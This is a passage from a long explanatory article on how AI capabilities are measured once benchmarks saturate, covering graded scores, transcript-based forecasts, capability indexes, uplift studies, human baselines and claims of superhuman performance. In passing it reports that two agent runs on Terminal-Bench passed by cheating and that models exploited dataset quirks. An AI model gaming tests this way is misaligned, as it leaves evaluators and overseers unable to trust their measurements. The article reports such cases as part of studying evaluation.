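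The score also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra's two successes came from a single attempt at each conjecture within the $300 limit. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it resolved three more, including a conjecture that Erdős dated to 1931. It disproved that one in two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384. Across all attempts, the five results took more than $220,000 of computing. The 3% score is therefore fair for comparing models under the same conditions, but it isn't an upper bound on what GPT-6 Astra can prove. Repeated attempts don't reliably help, however. The model made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, and resolved none of them.

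Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't judge whether a proof contains an important new idea or whether the question was worth asking. Outside mathematics, Lean can be used for tasks with an exact specification, such as proving that a sorting program always puts its input in order. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a good medical diagnosis, a persuasive legal argument or a well-designed experiment. To test models on such work, evaluators still need people to judge the results, or a way to measure what happens when somebody acts on them.

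## Can different scores or studies of real work recover the lost signal?

Testing models on unsolved problems is a drastic answer to saturation, and it mostly suits mathematics. Evaluators can instead get more information from existing tasks by scoring them differently or reading how the models solved them. They can also study real work, by asking professionals to judge it or measuring how much faster people work with a model's help.

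### Epoch AI's recipe

In May 2026 Epoch AI advised anyone building a new reasoning test to give up at least one of four features that most old tests share: the tasks are text-only, they are short, they are easy to mark, and experts still do better on them than AI.

The IKEA test used photographs of furniture parts rather than text alone. For longer tasks, Epoch AI suggests card games such as Magic: The Gathering. Each game is short, but people improve by playing many in a row, and the patchy evidence so far suggests that models don't. A model could also try to write a C compiler that works as well as the ones programmers use. Simply giving a model more text to process looks less promising, because Claude Mythos scored 80% on one such test, where all earlier scores were under 40%.

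Test makers can use ordinary office work, such as analyzing a dataset and writing a publishable article about it, if they no longer require tasks to be easy to grade. Unsolved problems and optimization tasks are also options if experts don't have to outperform AI.

All of this takes more time and money than writing questions with an answer key, so evaluators can first check whether the old tests still contain information that the scores leave out.

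### Credit for beating the pass mark

Most agent benchmarks score each attempt only as a pass or a fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs of eight agent benchmarks and concluded that much of the saturation comes from the scoring, not from the tasks.

Dong and colleagues' clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which contestants look for the best solution they can find to an optimization problem. The official marking uses each model's contest score and sorts the top ten models into three tiers, with models in the same tier too close to separate. When they marked the same runs pass or fail, with a pass for at least matching the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten became a single tier. Nearly half of all the runs had beaten the median human,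 but the pass-or-fail marks didn't record by how much.

The usual remedy would be a higher pass mark. When Dong and colleagues required models to match the contest winner, the newer models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem. A single pass mark separates only models whose ability is close to it, so raising it to separate the stronger models makes the weaker ones harder to tell apart.

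Their alternative is a graded score:

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Here J is what the task measures, such as a program's running time. J_base is the value for a simple baseline, and J_ref is the value a human expert achieved. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the expert's level. Scores below 0 count as 0, scores above 3 count as 3, and an attempt that fails a basic correctness check gets 0.

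Suppose a program takes 80 seconds to run, and an expert gets it down to 20. Five models that each produce a correct program would score as follows:

| Running time | Pass or fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 40 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 2 |
| 1 second | Pass | 3 (3.16 before the limit) |

The logarithm gives equal credit for equal ratios, so each halving of the running time adds half a point, whether the times are in seconds or minutes. The limit of 3 stops any single task from dominating the average. Without the limit, if an expert had made a program only 1.001 times as fast, a model that doubled its speed would score 693 on that task.

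Some benchmarks already collect the numbers that this method needs. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test program times the new query, compares the time with a threshold, and then discards the time. Dong and colleagues changed 13 such tests to print the measurement and ran four models on them, three times per task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On one task all of their runs passed, but Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast as the baseline, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times as fast. The measurements also made it easier to spot two runs that had passed by cheating. With only three runs per task, however, there is only borderline evidence that graded scores separate the tied models overall.

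The method can also help compare scores across versions of a benchmark, which was a problem for Humanity's Last Exam. If the baseline and the expert's result stay fixed, old and new tasks can share a scale. Dong and colleagues tested this by splitting ALE-Bench into an easier "old" half and a harder "new" half. Running three reference agents on both halves linked the two almost as accurately as rerunning every old model.

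Graded scores help much less on other benchmarks. On MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions, pass/fail marking already sorted the top ten into four tiers, and the graded score produced only three. Many tasks also have nothing to grade beyond pass or fail. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent either fixes the bug or doesn't.

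SWE-bench Verified's pass/fail results are too coarse to rank the top agents. The top ten are within 3.6 points of each other, but only a gap of about 6.3 points or more reliably separates two agents. A stricter set of tests rejects 17.7% of the typical agent's passing solutions. Correcting for this reverses 8 of the 18 untied neighboring pairs in the ranking, but so does deleting the same share of passes at random. The order of neighboring agents is therefore mostly noise, and Dong and colleagues recommend reporting tiers instead of ranks.

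Raising the pass mark can greatly change the headline figure even when it hardly changes the ranking. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, gives each result an overall score and counts 85% as a pass. About 32% of runs pass. The pass rate would be 54% with a pass mark of 75%, and only 7% with a pass mark of 95%. The ranking hardly changes between 75% and 90%. The pass rate is therefore useful for comparing agents, but a claim such as "agents can do a third of everyday digital work" depends heavily on the chosen pass mark.

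### Reading how models solve easy tasks

Two students can both answer 42% to the flower question, one in two lines and the other after trying three wrong formulas. Their marks are the same, but a teacher who reads their work would expect them to do very differently on a harder exam.

Models leave similar evidence in their transcripts, which record what they wrote and did while solving a task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutions, examines whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict results on harder ones. The researchers used past results to imitate saturation:

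1. They took the models from one half-year as references and the models from the next half-year as targets.
2. They treated a task as saturated if the three best reference models had all solved it. The other tasks were the hard ones.
3. They gave a language model pairs of transcripts, all from correct solutions to saturated tasks, and had it compare the ability behind them.
4. They turned these comparisons into a predicted ability for each target, using the reference models for calibration, and checked the prediction against the target's results on the hard tasks.

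Since every transcript ended in a correct answer, the judge could learn only from how a model had worked. As a comparison, the researchers used a forecast without transcripts, which gives every new model the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the average squared error for 16 target models:

| Forecast | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
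| Without transcripts | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| With pairs of transcripts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Taking square roots gives a typical error that falls from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. If the scale works like the one in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, half a unit is the difference between solving 50% and 62% of tasks of the same difficulty. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where a transcript also records what the model did with its tools. Simpler methods, such as measuring a transcript's length or asking the judge to score one transcript at a time, did much worse.

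However, the forecast without transcripts is easy to beat because it assumes no improvement, and new models are usually better than those of the previous half-year. Some of the gain may come from the judge detecting that newer models are better, which evaluators could have guessed from the release dates. A forecast that assumed the usual rate of progress would have been a tougher comparison.

The method also failed badly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared among the study's targets in early 2025. In mathematics, judges calibrated on older models rated the new ones 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the squared error. A safety team that relied on the method would have underestimated the new models just as abilities jumped.

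Outside evaluators usually can't see the full reasoning of closed models, and hiding it raised the squared error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Even so, the method beat the simple forecast in coding for all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The need for reference models with known abilities is harder to avoid, because the calibration depends on them and the researchers measured those abilities on tasks that weren't saturated. If the newest models solve every available task, evaluators can still compare their transcripts but can't use the models as references for the next generation.

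### Joining many tests into one scale

A benchmark distinguishes between models only for the short time when they are neither too weak nor too strong for it. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks together, so that each one covers part of a longer scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method, which started with about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It assumes that

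score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. This is the same curve that Marro and colleagues use for single questions, with a slope added. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores.

Suppose every slope is 1, and one model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. According to the formula, its capability is 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. Now suppose Ann's model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%, and Ben's takes only the hard one and scores 27%. Ann's model is 2 units above the easy benchmark. Ben's is 1 unit below the hard one, which puts it 2 units above the easy one too. The two models therefore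 get the same capability, although they have never taken the same benchmark.

Combining existing benchmarks into a single index takes little extra work, because it needs no new tests, and it makes long trends visible. Ho and colleagues also simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress and could reliably detect it within two to three months. That could provide an early warning if AI systems started to speed up AI research. They accept that a single number is a simplification and that the index has the same faults as its benchmarks. For example, if developers train their models toward popular tests, the index will rise with the scores.

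The index also can't recover much from a benchmark after saturation. By its formula, going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of capability, but going from 98% to 99% takes 0.70. On a 500-question exam, each step is five questions. Near the top, a few lucky guesses or errors in the answer key could therefore look like a large difference in ability, so placing the best models requires other, harder benchmarks.

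### Does ability come in equal units?

People often use the index to say how fast AI is improving, which requires a unit that means the same everywhere on the scale. Going from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius, for example, is the same increase in temperature as going from 30 to 31. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has such a unit. If one person gets six out of ten on a math test and another gets four, the first is probably better at math, but it would be silly to conclude that they are 50% better.

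The index converts scores into units of capability, but the size of those units depends on the curve its makers chose. Under the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves can fit the data about as well, and they would keep the models in roughly the same order but space them differently. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve matters little for the broad trend, and more for questions such as whether one new version was a bigger advance than another.

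Time horizons are measured in hours, but each additional hour may not represent the same gain in ability. METR's estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Steady improvement in ability would then produce an exponential rise in time horizons, so METR's steep curve and the much straighter line of Epoch AI's index would reflect the same progress.

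Lewis is more worried about which benchmarks go into the index. Test makers design new benchmarks to separate the newest models, so the tests change along with what they measure. The index appears to speed up in 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. But many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning also came out around then, and benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, on average. The acceleration may partly reflect a shift toward the kind of task the new models were best at. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

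These objections weaken some uses of the index more than others. It can still show that one model is better than another across many tests. It is much weaker support for a claim that progress was twice as fast this year as last year, since a different curve could change the answer. Its reliability as an early warning is somewhere in between. Smoothly stretching or squeezing the scale can bend a trend but can't create a sudden break, so the curve alone couldn't explain a sharp acceleration. A new set of benchmarks could, though. Epoch AI could check for this by calculating the trend from a fixed set of tests, until models saturated those too.

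A high position on the index also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Marking by people who already judge such work

Many professions already have ways of judging work that has no answer key. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges used the same criteria to mark solutions by AI systems and by students. Epoch AI points out that the organizers had refined their marking scheme over decades, so nobody had to invent one. It suggests extending the idea to other fields by asking whether an AI system could win a best paper award at a machine learning conference, publish an article in a law review or win a short-story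 contest.

Judges in these settings can notice things that an automatic test would miss, as the First Proof referees did when solutions glossed over the hardest steps. People submit work under the same rules, so the results also allow a comparison with humans. But a prize sets an extremely high pass mark. An award that goes to one paper a year gives only one result a year and doesn't show how close the other entries came. Journals make decisions more often, but those decisions depend on fashion and on which reviewers the editor finds. If AI systems submit thousands of papers, reviewers may also not have time to judge any of them carefully.

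Professionals often disagree with each other, too. For *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, four expert planners marked a sample of plans against a list of requirements. Their agreement averaged 0.43 on the kappa scale, where 0 means judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree. If each planner passed half of the items, two planners would agree on about 72% of them on average, compared with 50% by chance.

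A language model does the regular marking for the benchmark, and its verdicts agreed with the planners' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.54. A majority verdict is easier to agree with because it is usually steadier than any one person's, so this result doesn't mean that the model judges plans better than the planners do. Evaluators can reduce the noise by having several professionals mark each piece of work, but each extra judge adds to the cost.

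Another option is to compare an agent's work directly with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that people have already completed and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the human's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but if agents get close to 100%, this test will have the same problem as ALE-Bench's comparison with the median human, because work far better than the professional's counts no more than work that equals it.

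### How much faster people get with a model

An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. It avoids some of the trouble with scales, because the result can be a number of working hours. It can also include the parts of real work that benchmarks leave out, such as deciding what to ask the model for and noticing its mistakes.

METR's best-known study of this kind took place in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

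METR started a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, the ten developers who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero. By February, METR (2026) had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

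Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take ten hours each with or without AI, and the other five take 20 hours each without it but only two with it. AI would cut the total from 150 hours to 60, a saving of 60%. If the developer submits only the first five, the study finds no saving. METR thinks such selective submission probably made its estimates too low, though it seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have deterred people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

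A newer design removes the choice of task and lets everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants tried to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

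Unlike a benchmark with a pass mark, this design can detect a difference between two models that both pass every test, and participants are unlikely to reach a maximum score because the running time can keep falling. But METR tried only one task, and a model that is unusually good at speeding up programs might help much less with designing an experiment. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it also can't show how much either model helps compared with no model.

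Such studies need many participants because people work at different speeds. Suppose a participant one standard deviation faster than average needs half the usual time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true speed-up of 1.8 times, METR would need about 22 people with each model. For a speed-up of 1.2 times, which could still matter a great deal over a year of research, it would need about 227 with each. At eight hours per person, comparing two models on one task would take more than 3,600 hours of skilled work, and the models might be out of date by the end.

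The choice of task also affects what the result means. In May, METR (2026) distinguished between old tasks, which people would do on a typical day without AI, and new tasks, which they do once they have it. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day writing code and four hours in meetings, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The old day's work now takes five hours instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/5, or 1.6. If the researcher uses the three free hours to write more code, the new day's work would take 20 hours without AI, 16 for coding and four for meetings, so the uplift on new tasks is 20/8, or 2.5.

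The value of the researcher's work should rise by a factor of more than 1.6, because the researcher chose to do the extra coding, but less than 2.5, because much of that code wasn't worth writing when it took four times as long. An experiment on a fixed task doesn't measure how people would rearrange their day, so METR has to use other evidence to judge how much AI speeds up a whole company's research, as it tried to do in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

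## What would it mean to call a model superhuman?

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people, not whether it does the work better than they do. Calling a model superhuman means claiming that it is better at the work, which can mean very different things. The model might outperform the average person or every expert alive, in one field or in nearly all of them, and with the same time and tools as the people or far more.

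### Better than whom, at what, and with what?

Suppose examiners give a model three exams, in genetics, contract law and bridge design, and allow it at most four hours for each. Twenty specialists in each field take the exam in their own subject, and a sample of ordinary adults takes all three. These are the invented results:

| Who takes the exam | Genetics | Contract law | Bridge design |
|---|---|---|---|
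| Average adult, four hours | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Typical specialist, four hours | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Best of the 20 specialists, four hours | 88% | 85% | 90% |
| Five specialists working together, four hours | 92% | 86% | 93% |
| Typical specialist, one week with books | 91% | 84% | 92% |
| The model, four hours | 90% | 89% | 65% |

The model beats the average adult in all three subjects. It beats the typical specialist in genetics and law but not in bridge design, and it beats a team of five only in law. In genetics, it scores 20 points higher than a typical specialist given equal time, but one point lower if the specialist gets a week and some books.

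Nobody in the table has specialized in all three subjects. A top geneticist who knew only as much law and engineering as the average adult would average 39% across the exams, while the model averages 81%. The model could therefore outperform any single person across the three fields and still be worse at designing bridges than an ordinary engineer. Even "better than the best expert" depends on how many experts are tested, since the best of 2,000 specialists would probably score higher than the best of 20.

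Published definitions use different rows of this table. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a well-educated adult. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates a widely used scale by Morris and colleagues. That scale has levels at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults and reserves "superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone.

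Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a much higher bar for superintelligence. They define it as a system that reliably outperforms, on virtually all tasks, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. They limit the technology because people with unlimited tools could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by building one and using it. The definition is clear, but nobody could run the comparison it requires.

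Averages can also hide odd failures. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) asks whether a chess system that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur would be good at chess. Anyone claiming that it is better than people would have to specify which opponents count.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a real competition in 2025 where the same ambiguity arose. Eight teams, made up of about 40 strong math undergraduates and subject experts, had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from the tiers below Tier 4. The average team solved 19% of the problems and o4-mini solved 22%. But the best team solved 26%, and the eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right.

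None of these numbers is obviously the right human baseline. The 19% is probably too low, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The 35% is probably too high, because people got up to eight attempts at each problem and the model got only one. The model also took only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants reported in a survey that they spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favorite one. Better models have since replaced o4-mini, but anyone running such a competition today faces the same choices.

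### The warning from language benchmarks

Researchers were announcing superhuman scores in language understanding several years ago. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how two popular benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU) measured human performance. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best systems beat the human baseline on six. On SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about Wikipedia passages, the human baseline ranked 30th on the leaderboard.

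The comparisons had several faults:

- People and systems often took different tests. On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only between 3% and 40% of the items. For the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, that meant 100 items out of 3,245.
- Some people had little reason to try hard. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. For SQuAD 2.0, researchers asked them to spend one minute on each question.
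- The human score meant different things on different tasks. Some researchers took a majority vote among several people, some averaged individual scores, and some compared one worker's answer with those of the others.
- Some answer keys were wrong. In one question about what changes an object's motion, the key accepted "Mass of the object" and rejected "The object's mass". A careful reader has to lose a mark there.

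Not all of these choices made people look worse. Some baselines used a majority vote among five workers, which is usually more accurate than one worker's answer, so they were closer to a small team's score than to an individual's.

Unclear questions were a problem too. In a SuperGLUE task called WiC, the test-taker decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants tried six of the items, and most of them disagreed with the answer key on three. For instance, 18 thought that "picture" meant the same in a depressing picture of life in Poland as in a man's clear picture of himself, but according to the key, the meanings differ.

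Declerck and colleagues also describe how systems could score well without understanding the text. In some tests of whether a conclusion follows from a statement, models did surprisingly well without seeing the statement. Crowdworkers had often used negation words when writing the false conclusions, and a model could learn that pattern from the training examples. BERT, a leading model of the time, fell from near-human accuracy to chance or below when researchers wrote new items on which such patterns gave the wrong answer. On a set of factual questions, another model's accuracy fell from 76% to under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

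A study of GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, separately compared people and systems on items where five people all agreed. On those items, the comparison shifted in people's favor by more than three points on average. Part of that shift is automatic, since selecting for agreement also removes many of the items people get wrong. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clear items than on the whole test, which also contains errors and ambiguous items. That is hard to explain unless the systems had learned quirks of the dataset.

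Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were superhuman or that people were still better. The systems at the top of those leaderboards were trained specifically for each task, so the same shortcuts may matter less for today's general models. But a human baseline from hurried, badly paid workers is too low for a comparison with any model.

### How researchers collect human baselines now

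Many of these faults were still common in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and missing margins of error.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard from that year (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers most of them. It lists what a developer should disclose about tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. If a test has a human baseline, the report should give the number of people, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, and their scores with a margin of error. It should also describe any differences from the test the model took, the time and resources people had, and what motivated them to do well. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people, like models, may need some effort from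 the evaluator before they show what they can do. Without it, the baseline comes out too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer can comply fully and still have a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps in compliance.

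Several benchmarks from 2026 have much better baselines than SuperGLUE had. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological work by AI agents, the evaluators recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and checked their résumés. Each had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for finishing it, or at least $40 an hour. The evaluators banned AI assistance and enforced this with screenshots and by comparing submissions with models' answers. But a flat fee rewards people for finishing quickly, and a bonus for good results might have raised the baseline.

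*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on the outcomes of scientific experiments, gave each person questions in their own field. People answered once without help and again with the background information that models received, so people and models can be compared under both conditions.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests judgment in choosing and interpreting experiments, and does more than most to equalize conditions for humans and AI systems. The 24 researchers it tested had the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and the same model wrote the code for both. Each researcher was also paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. The baseline for a task is the best human attempt, but a task may have had only two attempts. A model that beats the baseline may therefore have beaten only the better of two experts, which is a good result but still far from beating the best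 expert in the field.

Researchers also disagree about which people to test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the model. Evaluators would then report what percentage of the sample the model outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. This would show weaknesses that a single average hides.

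A model can rank at a high percentile among adults and still fall short of specialists. If one adult in 1,000 is a trained geneticist, a model could outperform 99.8% of adults at genetics and still do worse than every geneticist. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a model at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

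Romero and colleagues want to compare models with the whole world's population. On their scale, a task's level is −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who could do it and B sets the size of each step. If B is 10, a task that one person in 1,000 can do is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from groups that have taken tests, such as schoolchildren in international assessments. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of its subgroups. That is a reasonable check, but going from schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much larger jump than going from subgroups to the sample they belong to.

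### What an answer key can't show

Even with an excellent human baseline, errors in a human-written answer key limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 25 of the 500 answers in a key are wrong, a faultless model scores 95%, which is the test's noise ceiling.

Suppose a professor learned the subject from the same outdated textbook as the people who wrote the key. The professor gets 465 of the 475 sound questions right. On the 25 faulty ones, the professor gives the key's wrong answer 20 times and the correct answer five times. The professor therefore scores 485 marks, or 97%, with only 470 correct answers, while a model that answered all 500 questions correctly would score 95%.

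An error rate of 5% is realistic. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that at least 3.3% of the answers are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Disagreement with the answer key can be much higher where questions call for judgment. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people's answers to questions from nine common benchmarks matched the keys only 69.7% of the time on average. A model that matched those keys 80% of the time would be above the human baseline, but it might only be better at guessing which answers the key's writers had in mind.

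RVL-CDIP is a document classification benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which programs sort into 16 types such as letters and invoices. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked every page and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. If the test portion has the same error rate, a program that classified every page correctly would score 89.5%. The best reported score is 98.8%, which would mean that program reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

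It could do so because the training pages have the same kinds of errors. About 35% of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, which may carry the same wrong label. A program that sorted every page correctly without ever having seen the labels would score more than nine points lower.

A test with a human-written answer key can still provide evidence that a model is better than human experts. The people who write the key may have weeks, reference books and colleagues to check their work, so the key can be far more accurate than an expert sitting the exam. If a model matches the key much more often than those experts do, it is probably better than they are under exam conditions. But it can't outscore the people who wrote the key, because their answers score 100% by definition. When the model and the key disagree, somebody has to determine which is right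 in another way, such as a proof, an experiment or a new review by experts who don't know which answer came from the model.

Phan and colleagues write that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science. A high score alone would not suggest that a model could do research on its own or that it was an AGI, because the exam has structured academic problems and no open-ended research. They also write "expert-level" rather than "better than experts". Because the questions cover over a hundred subjects, "expert-level" has to refer to a different expert in each field.

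### What a claim about "across domains" has to specify

Claiming superiority across domains also requires combining results from different fields, and averaging them is risky. In the invented table, the model averages 81% and the typical specialists average 70%, although the model scores lower than they do in bridge design. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten benchmarks on which a model had the top average. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the lead was too small to matter, didn't hold across most tasks, or depended on a particular dataset.

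*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a stricter rule. For each group of related tasks, it calculates

m = (q_A − q_H) / σ

Here q_A is the AI system's average score, q_H is the average score of a team of experts under the same constraints, and σ is the standard error of the gap. The system wins the group if m is at least 2, and its coverage is the share of groups it wins. Suppose every gap in the invented table has a standard error of 2 points. Against the teams of five, m is −1 in genetics, 1.5 in law and −14 in bridge design. Coverage is therefore zero, since even the model's three-point lead in law could be luck. Against typical specialists, m is 10, 10.5 and −3.5, so coverage is two thirds.

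The rule has two gaps that a claimant could exploit. With enough tasks, the standard error becomes so small that even a trivial lead passes, so the claim also needs a minimum margin. Coverage also depends on how the fields are divided. If the examiners split law into contracts, taxes and patents, and the model beats typical specialists in all three, its coverage rises from two thirds to four fifths even though the model hasn't changed.

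*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, therefore requires the list of domains to be fixed before anyone sees the results. It also asks whether a definition makes clear which people the system has to beat, and whether the system has to set its own goals or may rely on prompts. A claim of superiority across domains is testable only if it specifies at least the following:

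- The people: who they are, how many took part, and whether the model has to beat their typical score, their best score or their joint work.
- The domains and the tasks in each, fixed in advance, and the share of domains the model has to win.
- The time, money, tools and number of attempts on each side, including whether people may use AI and how much human guidance the model gets.
- The marking, including who decides when the model disagrees with the answer key.
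- The smallest lead that counts, and how confident the evaluators have to be that it isn't luck.

For example, somebody could claim that a model will beat the average of 30 practicing specialists by at least five points, with 95% confidence, in at least nine of ten listed professions. Each side would get one attempt at each of 100 new tasks per profession, with eight hours, internet access and $500 per task. The specialists couldn't use AI, and nobody could help the model after giving it the instructions. Other experts would mark the work without knowing who or what had produced it.

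## Do current models exceed human experts across domains?

The evidence available in December 2026 supports a strong claim that models exceed human experts in a few fields, but counts against the claim that they do so across domains. It comes from separate studies of software, mathematics, persuasion and office work, each with its own human comparison group, and some of the most striking results have no such group. For instance, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both got through AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, but nobody has reported how human hackers would do on it. A fair test of the general claim would compare a model with a few dozen specialists in each of about ten professions, on new tasks and under equal conditions.

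### Software and AI research

METR built longer tasks because its older ones had become too easy to measure the time horizons of the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks, which still have checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

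Some coverage rounded the 27-hour horizon up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. But 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days, and a model with that horizon fails half the tasks of that length.

The horizon is measured in human working time, but it doesn't show how often people succeed at the same tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of all 27-hour tasks, which makes it the equal of skilled people if they also fail half, but well behind them if they nearly always succeed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the failed human attempts that METR's averages leave out, which raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The human times could also all be too long or too short, for example because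 METR happened to hire unusually slow or fast people. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so if the same holds for the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Faisal adds that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

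On METR's coding and optimization tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR had tested. This direct comparison supports the claim that models are better than specialists, but only on well-specified tasks and against the people who took part, who may not include the best engineers in the field.

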